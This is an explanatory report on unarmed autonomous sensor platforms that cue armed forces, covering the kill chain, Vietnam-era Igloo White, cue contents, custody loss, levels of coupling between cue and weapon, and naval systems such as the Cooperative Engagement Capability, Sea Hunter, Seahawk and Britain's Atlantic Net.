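# Unarmed Autonomous Sensors That Cue Armed Forces, and Who Answers for the Attack

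## What an unarmed cueing platform is

An unarmed cueing platform is a military vehicle, vessel, aircraft or fixed post that carries sensors but no weapons, and that reports to a separate force where a possible target is and what it may be. This report is called a cue, and the ship, aircraft, unit or weapon that receives it and can attack is called the armed asset. Armies have long used scouts to find targets for other units to attack. Now the scout may be a machine with nobody on board, in which case software is the first to label a noise or a blip as a possible enemy. Soldiers routinely use the verb "cue", but the arrangement has no settled name, and most of the relevant writing is about related systems such as armed drones and targeting software.

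Suppose an unarmed, uncrewed vessel patrols a stretch of ocean, towing a sonar array. Its software detects a sound that resembles a submarine's machinery, in a place where no friendly submarine should be. The vessel alerts a crewed patrol aircraft, which flies over and searches. The aircraft's crew may then drop a torpedo.

### From finding to assessing

US forces commonly divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The vessel and the aircraft split these steps as follows.

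| Step | What it involves | Who does it in the submarine example |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be a target | The vessel |
| Fix | Working out where it is and, as far as possible, what it is | The vessel, roughly; then the aircraft with its own sensors |
| Track | Keeping the estimate of position and movement up to date | The vessel up to the hand-off, the aircraft after it |
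| Target | Deciding whether to attack, when and with what | The aircraft's crew and their commanders |
| Engage | Releasing the weapon | The aircraft's crew |
| Assess | Finding out what the attack did | Mainly the aircraft; the vessel's sonar may help |

Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that such a sequence is usually called "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain". He lists the cueing of potential targets to human operators among the functions in it that engineers have automated over the decades.

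A track is a continuously updated estimate of one object's position and movement. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Work quotes, defines it as a series of related contacts on a display. A single sonar contact gives a point, and a person or machine must judge that the next contact is related, meaning that it comes from the same object, before there is a track.

The hand-off is the transfer of the target and its accompanying information from the cueing platform to the armed asset. In the example, that information would be a position, a time, a course and speed if the vessel has them, and a label such as "probable submarine". Custody means unbroken tracking, so that the attacker can be sure of hitting the same object the sensor first picked up.

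Custody is easy to lose at the hand-off. If the vessel loses contact just after it sends the cue, a submarine moving at speed *v* may be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. At 10 knots, that circle covers about 79 square nautical miles after half an hour and about 314 after an hour, because the area grows with the square of the delay. An aircrew who then find a submarine inside the circle can only infer that it is the one the vessel heard. That inference is probably good in an empty ocean and worse where several navies operate.

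The engagement decision is the decision to use force against a particular target at a particular time. Here, the aircraft's crew or a commander who authorises them makes that decision. The vessel takes no part in it, but the aircraft is there only because of the vessel's cue, and the crew have learned from that cue what to expect before hearing anything themselves. Coupling is how directly a cue leads to force, and it ranges from an alert that a person reads to an automatic launch.

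### The nearest relatives

An armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper carries both a camera and missiles, so the same crew can watch a target and fire on it without a second force having to rely on their report.

A loitering munition is both the search vehicle and the weapon. Work describes one example, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States designed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly out as far as 70 miles, search a 62-square-mile area for missile launchers, and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared it would hit the wrong target, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

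The CAPTOR mine, which the United States fielded in 1979, is an armed counterpart to the submarine example. It was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, but did not respond to surface ships. With a radio in place of the torpedo, it would be close to a cueing platform. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack by CAPTOR as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

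A laser designator is closer to a cueing platform, since it too serves somebody else's weapon. The official Air Force historian Nalty (2005) recounts in *The War against Trucks* that during the Vietnam War, a gunship or a light observation aircraft could hold a laser beam on a truck while F-4 fighters, flying at ten thousand feet, dropped bombs that homed on the reflected light. Antiaircraft fire sometimes forced the designating crew to break off. The beam has to stay on the target while the bomb falls, so the designator takes part in the engagement, and its operator is looking at the target when the weapon arrives. By contrast, the attack could still go ahead if the uncrewed vessel sank just after sending its cue.

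Warning radars and decision-support software are harder to distinguish from cueing platforms. SAGE, the 1950s system that directed the air defence of the continental United States, included both. It drew on radars around the country's edge. A warning radar reports that something is coming, and people can respond without attacking, for example by taking shelter or asking questions over the radio. SAGE's computers, which had no sensors of their own, turned the radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators gave the order. The computers were providing decision support, which means analysing data from elsewhere and offering targets or options to the people who decide.

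These distinctions depend more on how a system is used than on its hardware. A radar post whose reports send an interceptor after one particular aircraft does the same job as the uncrewed vessel. Work notes that SAGE could later pass updates straight to the "shooters" with no person in between. In the submarine example, decision-support software may also sit between the vessel and the aircraft, merging the vessel's cue with others before anyone reads it.

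### Two questions about autonomy

A military platform can move and sense autonomously without any machine deciding whether to use force, though people tend to assume that an "autonomous" military machine decides to kill. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. Because this definition ties autonomy to a particular task, the survey treats mobility, intelligence and targeting separately.

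Whether a platform steers itself is a separate question from whether a human decides to use force. The uncrewed vessel may steer itself for weeks and sort through sounds with no operator watching, while the aircrew make every decision on force. The CAPTOR mine could not move, but it attacked without human approval. Sailors steer a warship fitted with the Aegis air-defence system, but the system has an automatic mode in which it can select and engage incoming missiles under their supervision. One could also build a boat that a person steers remotely throughout, but whose cues automatically trigger a missile launcher on shore.

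Following a 2012 US directive, since revised, Work excludes unarmed uncrewed platforms from the term "weapon systems". His principles would therefore not cover the vessel alone, whether or not they cover the vessel and the aircraft as a pair.

Classification comes between sensing and deciding, and the separation between them is weakest there. "Probable submarine" is formally a statement about a sound, but everything that follows depends on it, and if the software is wrong, the aircrew start from a false premise. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the performance of automated target recognition fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Their finding predates much of the recent progress in machine recognition, so it does not show how well a present-day vessel would perform.

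### Igloo White

The United States built a very large cueing system with stationary sensors in the late 1960s. North Vietnam was supplying its war in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos, and bombing the North had not stopped the traffic. In 1966, a group of scientists advising Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed scattering sensors along the trail and bombing what they detected. Nalty notes that the acoustic sensors were adapted from a type already used to hunt submarines.

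The anti-truck part of the programme later named Igloo White began operating on 1 December 1967. *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), written by an Air Force colonel who watched it in operation in March 1968, describes how it produced cues. Aircraft dropped strings of four to eight sensors beside a road. Some hung in the trees and detected sound, while others buried themselves in the soil and detected vibration. An aircraft circling overhead relayed their signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Every five minutes a messenger brought each target assessment officer a new printout showing which sensors had been active and for how long.

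The officer then looked for a pattern. If two sensors stood 850 metres apart and the second activated three minutes after the first, something was moving at 17 kilometres an hour. The length of the activations gave a rough count of vehicles. Gatlin describes one officer estimating that five trucks were heading north at that speed. The centre radioed the coordinates, type of target, speed and direction to an airborne command post. That post could send a forward air controller, a pilot who looks for targets and directs strikes, followed by bombers. The centre had no further control once it had recommended a target.

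Between 1 December 1967 and 24 March 1968 the centre sent 3,964 such reports. Controllers confirmed 446 of them, about 11 per cent, and aircraft struck 370. The low confirmation rate reflects how seldom anyone could check a report as much as how often the officers were mistaken. Of the 1,114 reports left unconfirmed in January, 374 carried the note "no visual contact". In most of the other 740, nobody could check properly because strikes were already in progress, weather covered the target, or no controller was free.

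They were certainly mistaken some of the time. Thunder, gunfire, exploding bombs and animals all set off the sensors, and some sensors went off for no reason. The patrol planes that dropped many of the sensors missed by an average of 262 to 715 metres in range, depending on the fortnight, and an officer who has a sensor in the wrong place on his map will also get the trucks' position wrong. The assessment officers complained to Gatlin that they rarely learned whether a call had been right, and he thought this made them less confident and less willing to declare targets.

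The link between sensors and strikes then became more direct. By Nalty's account, from November 1968 controllers near the assessment officers could call in a strike without going through the airborne command post. In a later technique, Commando Bolt, when certain sensors activated, fighter-bombers bombed map coordinates calculated in advance from the position of that sensor string, so the crews did not need to see a truck. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), an Air Force general conceded to reporters in 1971 that ground sensors could not locate each vehicle, which is why the aircraft covered a whole zone with area weapons.

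The North Vietnamese soon discovered the sensors. They destroyed some, drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, because one type of sensor reacted to the chemistry of sweat and urine. Nalty adds that a recording of truck noise might also have worked. Sensors fooled this way are still working correctly. They detect shaking ground or ammonia in the air, and somebody infers from this that trucks or troops are present.

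The results remain in dispute. The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, then 10,000 and 20,000 in the next two, but the published figures do not show how many of these the sensors had found. Senate staff noted in 1971 that the latest total exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent, a reduction that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. The magazine also cites an Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. This match is weaker support than it looks because, as Nalty points out, the large truck orders of 1971 could just as easily have been preparation for the offensive of the following spring.

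The doubt most relevant to cueing came from Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Air Force command responsible. He did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had killed a single truck. This does not show that it killed none. But Commando Bolt was the version in which people did the least visual checking between the cue and the bombing, and when nobody has seen the target before an attack, it is hard to tell afterwards what the attack hit.

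In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, much of which had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The general commanding the Pacific Air Forces asked how the sensors could have missed these weapons. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that many of them had probably come by roads that the Americans did not know about and that therefore had no sensors.

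## How a detection is handed to an armed force

Igloo White's assessment officers reduced a page of sensor activations to a short radio message and left the target to others. On an uncrewed vessel, software does most of the officers' work, but the hand-off follows similar steps. The sensor detects something, the software classifies it and checks its confidence against a threshold, and a message goes out. Another force receives the message and has to reacquire the object, which means finding it again with its own sensors.

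Detection means only that something stands out from the background, such as a steady hum slightly louder than the sea. To classify the hum, the software compares it with the sounds of known machinery and gives it a label and a score for how well the label fits. If the score passes the threshold, the vessel sends a cue.

Someone has to choose that threshold in advance. Raising it reduces false cues but makes the vessel miss more real submarines. The choice is harder because submarines are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the vessel picks up a thousand other sounds for every submarine, and its software mistakes 1 per cent of them for submarines. It will send about ten false cues for each true one, even if it never misses a submarine. A score of 0.9 therefore need not mean a 90 per cent chance that a submarine is there.

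When the cue arrives, a person or a program must decide whether it refers to a new object or one already on the display. A mistake can make one object appear as two, or two as one. Young (2005), in *Future Integrated Fire Control*, calls these mistakes correlation errors and wants a network to eliminate them before one unit fires using another's data. Young worked for the defence company Northrop Grumman and was writing about air and missile defence.

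Reacquisition is often easier than the first detection. A radar normally has to pass certain thresholds before it starts a track, so that clutter doesn't fill the display with false tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory about the US Navy system, explains that a precise cue lets a ship's radar skip these thresholds. The radar can then pick up the object farther away, sometimes with a single look. Skipping the thresholds is reasonable because a false alarm is much less likely in one small patch of sky than in all of it, but it makes the second detection partly dependent on the first. The second detection may also confirm only that an object is there. If the first sensor mistook a fishing boat for a patrol boat, a radar that finds a boat in the right place doesn't correct the mistake.

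### What a cue can carry

In Young's account, a cue contains an estimate of the target's location, track data, an assessment of its identity, or some combination of these. Real message formats can carry more. *What is Cursor on Target (CoT)?*, a page of software documentation, describes a format for sharing positions and other tactical information. Each message has an identifier, a type, a time, an expiry time, a code for how the sender obtained the information, and a position with a horizontal and a vertical error. The page's example gives error figures for the position but not for the type. A sender who wanted to state the chance that a type such as "submarine" is wrong would have to put it in the message's additional details.

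| Field | What the receiver cannot know without it |
|---|---|
| Position | Where to look. A bearing alone gives a line, with the object somewhere along it. |
| Position error | How wide to search, and whether something found two miles away could be the same object |
| Time of detection | How far the object may have moved since |
| Course and speed | Which direction to search first, and how quickly the search area is growing |
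| Class, such as "probable submarine" | What to look for, and whether it is worth sending anyone |
| Confidence | Whether the label was nearly certain or only just passed the threshold |
| Source and method | Whether a person checked the label, and whether two cues come from the same sensor |
| Track number | Whether a second message is about the same object |
| Image or raw data | Whether the receiver would have chosen the same label |

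A field can also be filled in but misleading. If software spends 20 minutes analysing a sound and then stamps the cue with the time of sending, a contact moving at 10 knots has covered more than three nautical miles since the sound was recorded, and the receiver will draw the search circle too small. An expiry time can also be too long. The Cursor on Target example expires after a day, which is reasonable for a stationary object, but a vessel moving at 10 knots could be 240 nautical miles away by then.

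Raw data is the only item in the table that lets the receiver check the classification independently. But it takes far more transmission capacity than a one-line message, and it helps only if someone at the other end can interpret it. A sonar recording, for example, would probably not help a fighter pilot.

### A single alert compared with unbroken custody

The following example is invented. A cueing platform places a contact within 1 nautical mile of a point, so the contact is somewhere in a circle of about 3 square nautical miles. It is moving at 10 knots on an unknown heading, and the platform loses it immediately after sending the cue. An aircraft arrives an hour later. By then the contact may have travelled 10 miles in any direction from anywhere in the original circle, so the aircraft must search a circle with a radius of 11 miles:

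area = π(*r* + *vt*)² = π(1 + 10 × 1)² ≈ 380 square nautical miles

Here *r* is the initial position error, *v* the contact's speed and *t* the delay. In the submarine example, the area is 314 square miles if the initial position is exact, and one mile of initial error adds another 66 square miles.

The circle keeps growing while the aircraft searches it. At the end of the first hour it is growing by about 11.5 square miles a minute, and if the aircraft searches more slowly than that, the unsearched area increases. If the cue gave the contact's course to within 15 degrees either side, and the contact kept to it at 10 knots or less, the search area would be about 55 square miles instead of 380.

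If the platform instead tracks the contact for the whole hour and keeps sending updates, the aircraft still has only about 3 square miles to search, and its crew can be fairly sure that the object they find is the one the platform detected. After a single alert, the crew can be less sure of this as time passes.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much weaker. Assume the contact is a small boat, and that other boats matching the cue's description are scattered at random, one for every 1,000 square miles. An aircraft's radar can sweep the whole circle quickly, so the difficulty is identifying the right boat. If *m* is the expected number of other matching boats in the circle, and the crew settle on the first match they find, the chance that they have the wrong boat is 1 − (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*. That is about 0.2 per cent at the moment of detection, 17 per cent after one hour and 46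 per cent after two. The density of boats is made up and real traffic bunches along shipping lanes, but the risk of attacking a different object rises with the delay for any plausible density.

The US Navy faced this problem with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, fielded in the early 1980s. As Work describes it, a crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an estimated range. If the missile found nothing there, it began a radar search of the area the target could have reached at full speed since launch. At roughly 500 knots, the missile needed half an hour to fly 250 miles. A 30-knot warship could move 15 miles in that time, and so be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square miles. The Navy never used this version in combat, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that it was short-lived, pointing to the target's movement and the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred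 miles away, which the fleet could not then do.

Several sensors can keep custody of a target better than one. When a lone radar loses sight of an aircraft, its computer usually "coasts" the track, moving it forward on the last known course in case the aircraft reappears nearby. If a second radar elsewhere can still see the aircraft, the track can continue on real measurements. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability does this automatically. It also checks continually whether one target has split into two or two have merged into one, according to Zinger and Krill in *Mountain Top*, an account of trials in 1996.

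### Five rungs of coupling

The ladder below divides coupling into five rungs, from the loosest to the tightest.

| Rung | What the cue does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Tells a watch officer that something may be there | Whether to believe it, whether to send anyone, and everything after that |
| 2. Assigned track | Puts a continuously updated track on a display | Which unit should take it, and whether that unit attacks |
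| 3. Proposed weapon | Feeds software that recommends a weapon for the target | Whether to accept, change or reject the recommendation |
| 4. Guidance-quality track | Supplies data precise enough to guide another platform's weapon | Whether to launch, perhaps without ever detecting the target independently |
| 5. Automatic launch | Sets off the weapon | Beforehand, whether to switch the system on, where and against what. Afterwards, whether to stop it, if there is time. |

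A vessel that reports possible submarines to a crewed ship can operate on the first rung. Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026) reported that the US Navy's Sea Hunter and Seahawk, which carry equipment to send crewed ships data for anti-submarine work, were due to deploy in 2026. Even an alert can bypass the watch officer. In the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a ship's combat system can respond to a cue by pointing its own radar at the target without waiting for an order, if the track meets threat criteria that the ship has set. The ship has not used force at this stage, but its radar has been pointed at the object before anyone decided that it deserved attention.

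*Navy Integrates Weapon Systems with Unmanned Vehicles for New Surface Warfare Capability* (2014), a news release from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), describes a 2014 test on the Potomac River that comes close to the second rung. An officer watched identification and targeting data arrive from an uncrewed surface vessel and relied on it to order gunfire at a fictitious threat. He then corrected the aim using video from a small drone, from which software measured how far each shot had missed. The officer decided to fire, but the correction of fire was largely automatic. One engagement can therefore sit on different rungs at different stages, and calling it "under human control" may be accurate for only one of those stages.

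On the third rung, software works out which ship or aircraft has the best shot. Young proposed that every unit in a force run the same algorithms on the same data, so that all of them would reach the same recommendation at once. This would be faster than waiting for a central headquarters, and each local commander could still refuse. But the units' agreement would not independently confirm the target, because a false label in the shared data could lead all of them to recommend the same mistaken shot.

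Young distinguished manual, semi-automated and fully automated operation. In the fully automated mode, computers assign sensors and weapons directly and people exercise "command by negation", which means that an assignment stands unless someone overrides it. The difference between approving and not objecting matters most when the operator is busy, because a distracted operator who does nothing prevents a launch under an approval rule but allows it under command by negation.

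### The Cooperative Engagement Capability

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is the best-documented example of the fourth rung. It lets a US Navy ship shoot down an aircraft or missile that its own radar has never detected. The Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s, and it reached full operational capability in 2005. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Kunstmann, 2025) lists aircraft carriers, some Aegis cruisers and destroyers, and E-2 radar aircraft among the platforms that carry it, along with a mobile ground version for the Marines. Most CEC platforms are armed ships with crews, so the system is only partly comparable to an uncrewed cueing system. The E-2, though, has a radar and no weapons, so it is a crewed cueing platform.

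Over ordinary military data links, ships exchange tracks, which are finished estimates. Zinger and Krill point out that these tracks arrive late and suffer when a radar's signal fades. CEC ships exchange the underlying radar measurements of range, bearing and elevation, and each ship computes the tracks, giving more weight to the more accurate measurements. For example, if one radar is typically off by 100 metres and another by 200, the standard method gives the first four times the weight, and the combined error is about 89 metres. Ships that view a target from different angles gain more than this, because radar measures distance better than direction.

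Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) works only if the ships using it agree on where they are and which way their radars point. If one ship's radar is one degree out of line, it will misplace a target 30 miles away by about half a mile. CEC corrects for this with a process called gridlock, in which the ships compare their measurements of the same objects and adjust for the differences.

The Navy first fired missiles this way near Puerto Rico in June 1994. In the first test, an Aegis cruiser shot at a high-flying drone using only another cruiser's radar data, because the testers had kept the firing ship from contributing its own. Harder trials followed against drones that skimmed the sea behind heavy jamming, and the missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases. This account comes from *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, which the system's developers wrote, and the Navy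 launched the target drones itself. The tests are good evidence that the guidance worked, but weaker evidence about whether the ships could have picked out the right target in crowded airspace.

The article describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to operators, who handle another ship's data much as they would their own. They can display which sensors are contributing to a track. This transparency is valuable for speed, but it also means that an operator can launch on someone else's data without any particular reason to think about where it came from.

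CEC locates aircraft precisely, but a track accurate enough to guide a missile to an aircraft can still rest on an assumption about who is flying it. One designated ship can set identification rules for the whole network, based on speed, position relative to borders and airways, and replies to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. In one of the 1994 trials, most tracks carried the label "unknown assumed friendly", and the ship that was going to fire marked the drone as "unknown assumed enemy".

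Young distinguishes several ways of firing on remote data, which differ in what they leave to the firing ship. In "launch on remote", the ship fires on another unit's data, but its own sensor must pick up the target after launch to guide the missile. In "engage on remote", the ship may rely on the other unit's data until impact. In "forward pass", another unit takes control of the missile in flight. In all three, the firing ship decides whether to launch. In "remote fire", a unit that does not have the weapon makes that decision. If that unit were an uncrewed vessel whose software made the decision, the system would be on the fifth rung.

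The 1996 trials in Hawaii tested forward pass with sensors that had no weapons of their own. The radars were too heavy for any available aircraft, so the engineers put them 3,800 feet up a mountain, which stood in for an aircraft. A cruiser offshore engaged low-flying drones beyond its own horizon. By the usual formula for radar horizons, an antenna 50 feet above the water has a line of sight to a missile flying at 50 feet out to about 17 nautical miles. For an antenna at 3,800 feet, that range is about 85 nautical miles.

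In April 2021, a US destroyer off San Diego fired a missile at a target well beyond its line of sight. The US Navy's *Unmanned Battle Problem Missile Launch Integrates Manned and Unmanned Systems* (2021) reports that crewed and uncrewed systems established the track, and Seapower's *Navy's Unmanned Systems Battle Problem Features All-Domain Sensing* adds that a space system took part. The sensors located the target by detecting its emissions and emitted nothing themselves, so no radar signal warned it.

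At the fifth rung, existing practice comes mainly from air defence. Work explains that the automatic modes of Aegis and the Army's Patriot system exist for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that both can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. These modes were designed for warships and batteries with their own radars. If an unarmed sensor miles away supplied the data, the operators would be one step further from the evidence, though they might have longer to examine it. A missile flying at 600 knots covers 17 miles in less than two minutes but takes more than eight to cover 85. A distant sensor can therefore give people more time to decide, unless the designers use that time for an earlier automatic launch.

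### Why leave the sensor unarmed?

The Hawaiian trials illustrate one reason to separate sensors from weapons. The best place for a sensor is often a bad place for a weapon, or at least not the best one. A single sensor far forward can also serve several armed ships, letting the force choose the one with the best shot.

Cost and endurance also favor leaving off the weapons. The news site DefenseScoop lists range, endurance and affordability among the demonstrated advantages of uncrewed naval systems. Omitting weapons saves their weight and the equipment to store and launch them, so a vessel can carry more fuel or be smaller. That makes it practical to have many of them. According to Military Times, the US Navy went from four small uncrewed surface vessels to hundreds during 2025, though that figure counts vessels regardless of what they carry. The saving shrinks on the higher rungs of the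 ladder, where the equipment for sharing data can itself be heavy. In 1995 the CEC equipment for one ship weighed about 9,000 pounds, and engineers had to get it below 550 before it could go into an E-2 aircraft.

A navy can also accept losing such a vessel. The officer who ran the 2014 test described sending a small, persistent uncrewed system into hostile territory to spot for a warship's guns, and NAVSEA says the method spares the lives of forward observers. A vessel alone at sea for weeks is fairly easy to seize. Because it is unarmed, its captor would get no missiles, though the loss of its sonar and perhaps some software may still be serious.

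Unarmed platforms are also easier to approve. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes them, so its requirements do not delay their use. An ally may also find it easier to accept a surveillance vessel in its port than a missile boat. This advantage can disappear quickly if the vessel is later armed. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Saildrone, Lockheed Martin to Arm USVs for Hybrid Navy Fleet* reports that Saildrone, which makes long-endurance uncrewed vessels, agreed with Lockheed Martin to fit missile launchers to them and planned a live-fire demonstration for the summer of 2026. Anyone who accepted a vessel because it was unarmed would have reason to reconsider after such a refit.

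Separating the sensor from the weapon causes delay whenever the armed asset has to travel to the target or somebody has to read and relay the cue. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) removes much of this delay by having a missile ready and the data already flowing, but only for a force that stays constantly connected. Its ships can exchange data directly only within line of sight, although other units can relay it. In a December 2023 test on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, equipment failed on a supporting unit, and the testers could not evaluate how well the network distributed data, which was a main purpose of the test. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) describes the failure in its report *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, and also found too little data to judge the versions on three newer groups of ships. The failure shows that a cue depends on equipment in more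 than one place, though one failed unit in one test does not show that the system is unreliable.

Radio links can also be jammed, and a vessel that transmits may give away its position. Work raises a similar difficulty about the loitering munition LOCAAS. A data link would have made it possible to consult a person before an attack, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

Lost context is harder to prevent through engineering, because the sender may not know which details matter. A person who had watched a boat for an hour might have seen it stop every few minutes to haul in nets. If the cue reads "small boat, 10 knots, heading north", the aircrew will not know that the boat was fishing, and they may not see it fishing themselves because it may be on its way home when they arrive.

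## Cueing systems in use and under development

One way to keep track of a submarine is to follow it closely. If a trailing vessel loses contact for six minutes with a submarine travelling at 10 knots, it has about 3 square nautical miles to search. An aircraft that arrives an hour after the last contact has about 314. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began developing an uncrewed vessel that could trail submarines for weeks. The programme was the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV), and DARPA named the resulting ship Sea Hunter.

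The table compares that design with four other systems. Only Sky Fortress, Ukraine's network of microphones, has cued attacks in a war. The last column places each system on the ladder of coupling, as far as public descriptions allow.

| System | What it senses | What it does without a person | Whom it notifies | Who may use force | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTUV, as designed | Submarines, mainly by sonar | Searches, detects, classifies, follows | An anti-submarine commander | Ships and aircraft under that commander | 1 or 2 |
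| Atlantic Net (UK, planned) | Underwater activity | Helps detect submarines; details undisclosed | Warships and attack submarines | Their crews | 1 |
| US missile test, 2021 | Radio signals from a surface target | Takes bearings and relays them | A destroyer | The destroyer's crew | 4 |
| Sky Fortress (Ukraine) | The sound of drones | Detects drones, combines reports, plots a route | Mobile gun crews and other air defences | The same crews and air defences | 1 or 2 |
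| Sentry tower on the US border | People and vehicles, by radar and camera | Detects, labels, tracks | Border Patrol agents | The agents, under police rules | 1 or 2 |

### A vessel built to trail submarines

DARPA's programme page *ACTUV* describes a vessel intended to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, which run on batteries when submerged. The agency wanted the vessel to be fast enough that such a submarine could not escape it, at a fraction of the submarine's size and cost. No one would ever need to board it, and a person would supervise it by satellite link without steering it.

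Scott Littlefield, who managed the programme, explained to reporters in DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016) how work would be divided between people and the vessel. A person would send the vessel to an area of ocean, and it would plan its own route, keep clear of other ships and wait there. A person would then order a search. If the vessel detected a submarine, it would start following it without human approval, and it could report what it had found. Any other change of mission would need a human command.

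The software would classify a sound as a submarine and act on that classification, but only by following. Naval Technology's *SAIC's design for the ACTUV is fully modular* describes the maker's plan for the next step. (SAIC later split in two, and the half that kept the programme is now called Leidos.) In this version, the anti-submarine commander provides the first cue by sending the waiting vessel data on a suspected submarine. The vessel finds the rough position with a long-range sonar and refines it with higher-frequency ones. A magnetometer, which senses the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, adds more detail. At close range, the vessel uses sound to make an image of the submarine, classifies it and informs the commander.

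The commander can then order other forces to attack, or leave the vessel following the submarine, hoping its captain will realise he cannot escape and will go home. The second option is unusual for a cueing platform because the vessel's presence alone would put pressure on an enemy. The captain would know that whatever was following him was also reporting his position, and he might reasonably treat it as the first stage of an attack, whether or not it carried a torpedo.

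In SAIC's concept, the vessel also sends periodic, low-bandwidth reports on its contacts. If the commander receives only these reports, he probably gets a position and a label and has to take the classification on trust. SAIC also claims that software in the design would infer the intent of other craft, a much harder task than recognising a hull.

The early trials tested a more modest ability, avoiding collisions. DARPA (2016) announced that tests on a smaller boat had proved the software could obey the international rules for doing so. Littlefield was more cautious, saying that the software could work out which of two vessels should give way, which he called mainly a question of geometry, but could not yet recognise the whistles and bells that ships sound in poor visibility. A person would stay on board during the next tests in case the software did something unexpected. His team had also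 not yet decided whose submarine to use for sonar practice.

Littlefield said the first vessel cost $22 million to $23 million to build, against a target of $20 million for later copies, excluding design and software in both cases. DARPA modelled the running cost at $15,000 to $20,000 a day, or $1.05 million to $1.4 million for the planned 70-day mission. Littlefield doubted that anyone could easily steal one, because the collision-avoidance software would steer it away from anyone who came too close, and a boarding party would find no controls to use. Boarders could disable the vessel more easily than drive it into a foreign port.

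### Sea Hunter and Seahawk in 2026

DARPA handed Sea Hunter over to the Office of Naval Research after open-water tests, according to DARPA's *Sea Hunter transfers to Navy*. By the time of the transfer in January 2018, the Navy had already ordered an improved version, Seahawk, which Leidos delivered in 2021.

In *Unmanned Maritime Systems Update*, Small (2019), the Navy's programme manager for uncrewed vessels, assigned "distributed sensing" and the relaying of communications to medium vessels like these. Large uncrewed vessels would provide "distributed fires", meaning weapons spread over many hulls. If the Navy paired the two, both the cueing vessel and the armed vessel would sail without a crew, and whoever decided to engage would be elsewhere.

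The uncrewed vessel Seahawk joined the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. That autumn it accompanied the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, the first time an uncrewed vessel so large had deployed with a carrier group. The carrier left San Diego in late September according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, but on 8 October according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Maritime Executive also reports that Seahawk was unarmed when delivered, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, but that the Navy did not release its present configuration.

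It is also unclear how the carrier group uses what Seahawk detects. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, published before the deployment, Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer, expected the vessel to work as a distant sensor that could do much of a helicopter's surveillance for longer. It is slower than the carrier, though, and could fall behind. Bradley Martin of the research organisation RAND thought the Navy would want to know how reliably it could communicate with the vessel, and whether to keep it close or over the horizon. The Navy was still asking these basic questions about the hand-off ten years after the christening. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Navy to show that it has worked out how to use such vessels before it accepts them.

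Ocean News & Technology's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* lists the achievements that Leidos advertises, which are mostly about navigation. Seahawk avoids collisions and restricted areas, switches to another communications link if one fails, and can follow a course without GPS. Sea Hunter demonstrated "autonomous surveillance" at the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise, then sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego. These abilities matter for a vessel that has to stay at sea for weeks, but the list doesn't include trailing a submarine, which was the purpose of the original programme.

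### Atlantic Bastion

Britain plans to watch a whole stretch of ocean instead of following one submarine at a time. The Royal Navy launched Atlantic Bastion in December 2025 in response to Russian submarines and the threat to undersea cables (Royal Navy, 2025). It is one of three linked plans for the North Atlantic, alongside Atlantic Shield and Atlantic Strike (Naval News, *UK Royal Navy Details Multi-layered, All-Domain Approach to Building North Atlantic Deterrence*, 2025).

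Its first phase, Atlantic Net, is an unarmed cueing system on the lowest rung. In November 2026 the government announced a framework agreement with the British company Ocean Infinity Solutions, opening the way to £90 million of investment in sensors, uncrewed craft and AI. The Ministry of Defence's announcement, *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*, says the network will give submarine-hunting warships and Astute-class attack submarines earlier warning and a clearer picture. That description does not include choosing a weapon or starting an attack.

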